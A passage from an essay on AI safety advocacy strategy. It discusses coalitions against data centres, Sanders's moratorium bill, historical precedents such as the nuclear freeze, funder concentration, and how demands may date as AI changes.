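
### Data centres

Data centres raise a different problem, because safety campaigners and local residents can oppose the same building for unrelated reasons. Legislators can satisfy residents worried about noise, water or electricity bills without slowing AI. In September the House was preparing to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which NPR said was meant to protect households from rising energy costs linked to data centres. If such a law works, it could remove a reason to oppose construction and leave safety campaigners with fewer allies.

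The cues are mixed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says Sanders and Bannon have found common cause against data centres, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) describes Sanders's moratorium bill as a marker on the populist left. The local cause is apparently less partisan than the national bill. U.S. Senate (2026) records show the bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 25 March, the day Sanders introduced it.

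Local opposition is useful where a few hundred determined people can affect a decision, as at a county planning meeting. The campaign against the MX missile is a better precedent for this kind of alliance than the Green New Deal, because its members also had unrelated reasons for joining. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that loses one site for a data centre can look for another, possibly abroad, whereas a missile that Congress refused to fund did not get built.

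All the partners can agree on the demand "Stop this project", but they may disagree about when to lift the ban. Residents might agree to lift it in return for lower bills, and a union might do so in return for guaranteed construction jobs. The industry has already begun to exploit these differences. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes a trade group's warning that a moratorium would eliminate "hundreds of thousands of high-wage jobs". The warning is aimed at workers, whose support the bill's sponsors were seeking.

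### How AI differs from the precedents

Opinion on AI is less settled than opinion was on nuclear weapons or climate. The freeze campaign could build on long-settled views, whereas liberals have become much more worried about extinction from AI since 2023. The parties have not fully taken sides. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, but several Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis, have expressed concern about AI. Climate campaigners in 2019 had inherited a partisan divide, so a cross-party movement on AI has more to gain than they had. It also has more to lose, because a bad choice of partners or slogans could help create such a divide.

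AI industry leaders are also less united against restraint than fossil-fuel companies were. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, while a pro-AI funding network backed by investors and executives was spending on elections. Campaigners may be able to work with some companies. But large companies can afford rules that would ruin smaller competitors, so people who fear concentrated power have good reason to look carefully at who would benefit from the rules these companies support.

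AI safety campaigners may have much less time than the Commission for Racial Justice, which waited almost seven years for its executive order. Some AI researchers think the decisive period could be over sooner than that. The deadline affects whether a broad coalition is worth the time it takes to build. Suppose, using invented figures, that a narrow campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law each year, starting now, while a broad coalition takes three years to assemble and then has a 25% chance each year. The narrow campaign is more likely to have won a law by the end of year four, but the broad coalition is more likely to have done so by the end of year five.

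| Years from now | Narrow campaign has won | Broad coalition has won |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 34% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 44% |
| 10 | 65% | 87% |

The example assumes the coalition is starting from nothing. Campaigners could avoid most of the delay by working with unions and churches that already have members, and the declaration has brought in some of these. Urgency can also favour a broader message, because campaigners without time to teach people about an unfamiliar danger may have to begin with worries people already have. Short deadlines also make evidence on organisational survival less relevant, because a group that would close in 15 years may still finish its work.

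A few funders have an unusually large influence. The Future of Life Institute organised the declaration and the assembly and paid for the related advertising, and its co-founder Anthony Aguirre helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition. An organisation in that position can widen a movement's agenda without consulting thousands of members or losing their dues if they disapprove. The Sierra Club's losses are therefore a poor guide to what would happen. The freeze is a better guide because most of its large donors withdrew at about the same time after 1984.

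Concentrated funding also weakens Leicht's preferred design of separate groups for workers, artists and parents. These groups persuade officials because each seems to speak for real people. Leicht reports that senior administration officials track safety funders' money and readily dismiss advice they can link to it. If one donor paid for all the groups, an opponent could present them as a single campaign. A union that joins with its own money and members is therefore more valuable than a new organisation with the same message.

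Finally, the right demand may change as the technology does. Missiles and warheads changed slowly enough that a demand to stop testing, producing and deploying them kept its meaning for years. A similar demand about AI could go out of date within months. In Leicht's example, companies stop releasing their most advanced models to the public. Campaigners might celebrate this, but the companies could still be using the models internally, where outsiders would know less about them.

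Sanders and Casar dealt with this by putting a general ban in the Act and leaving detailed rules to the new department. Campaigners could then repeat one simple demand while experts updated the rules. But much of the policy would depend on whoever ran the department, and a president who opposed the ban could appoint someone to interpret it loosely.
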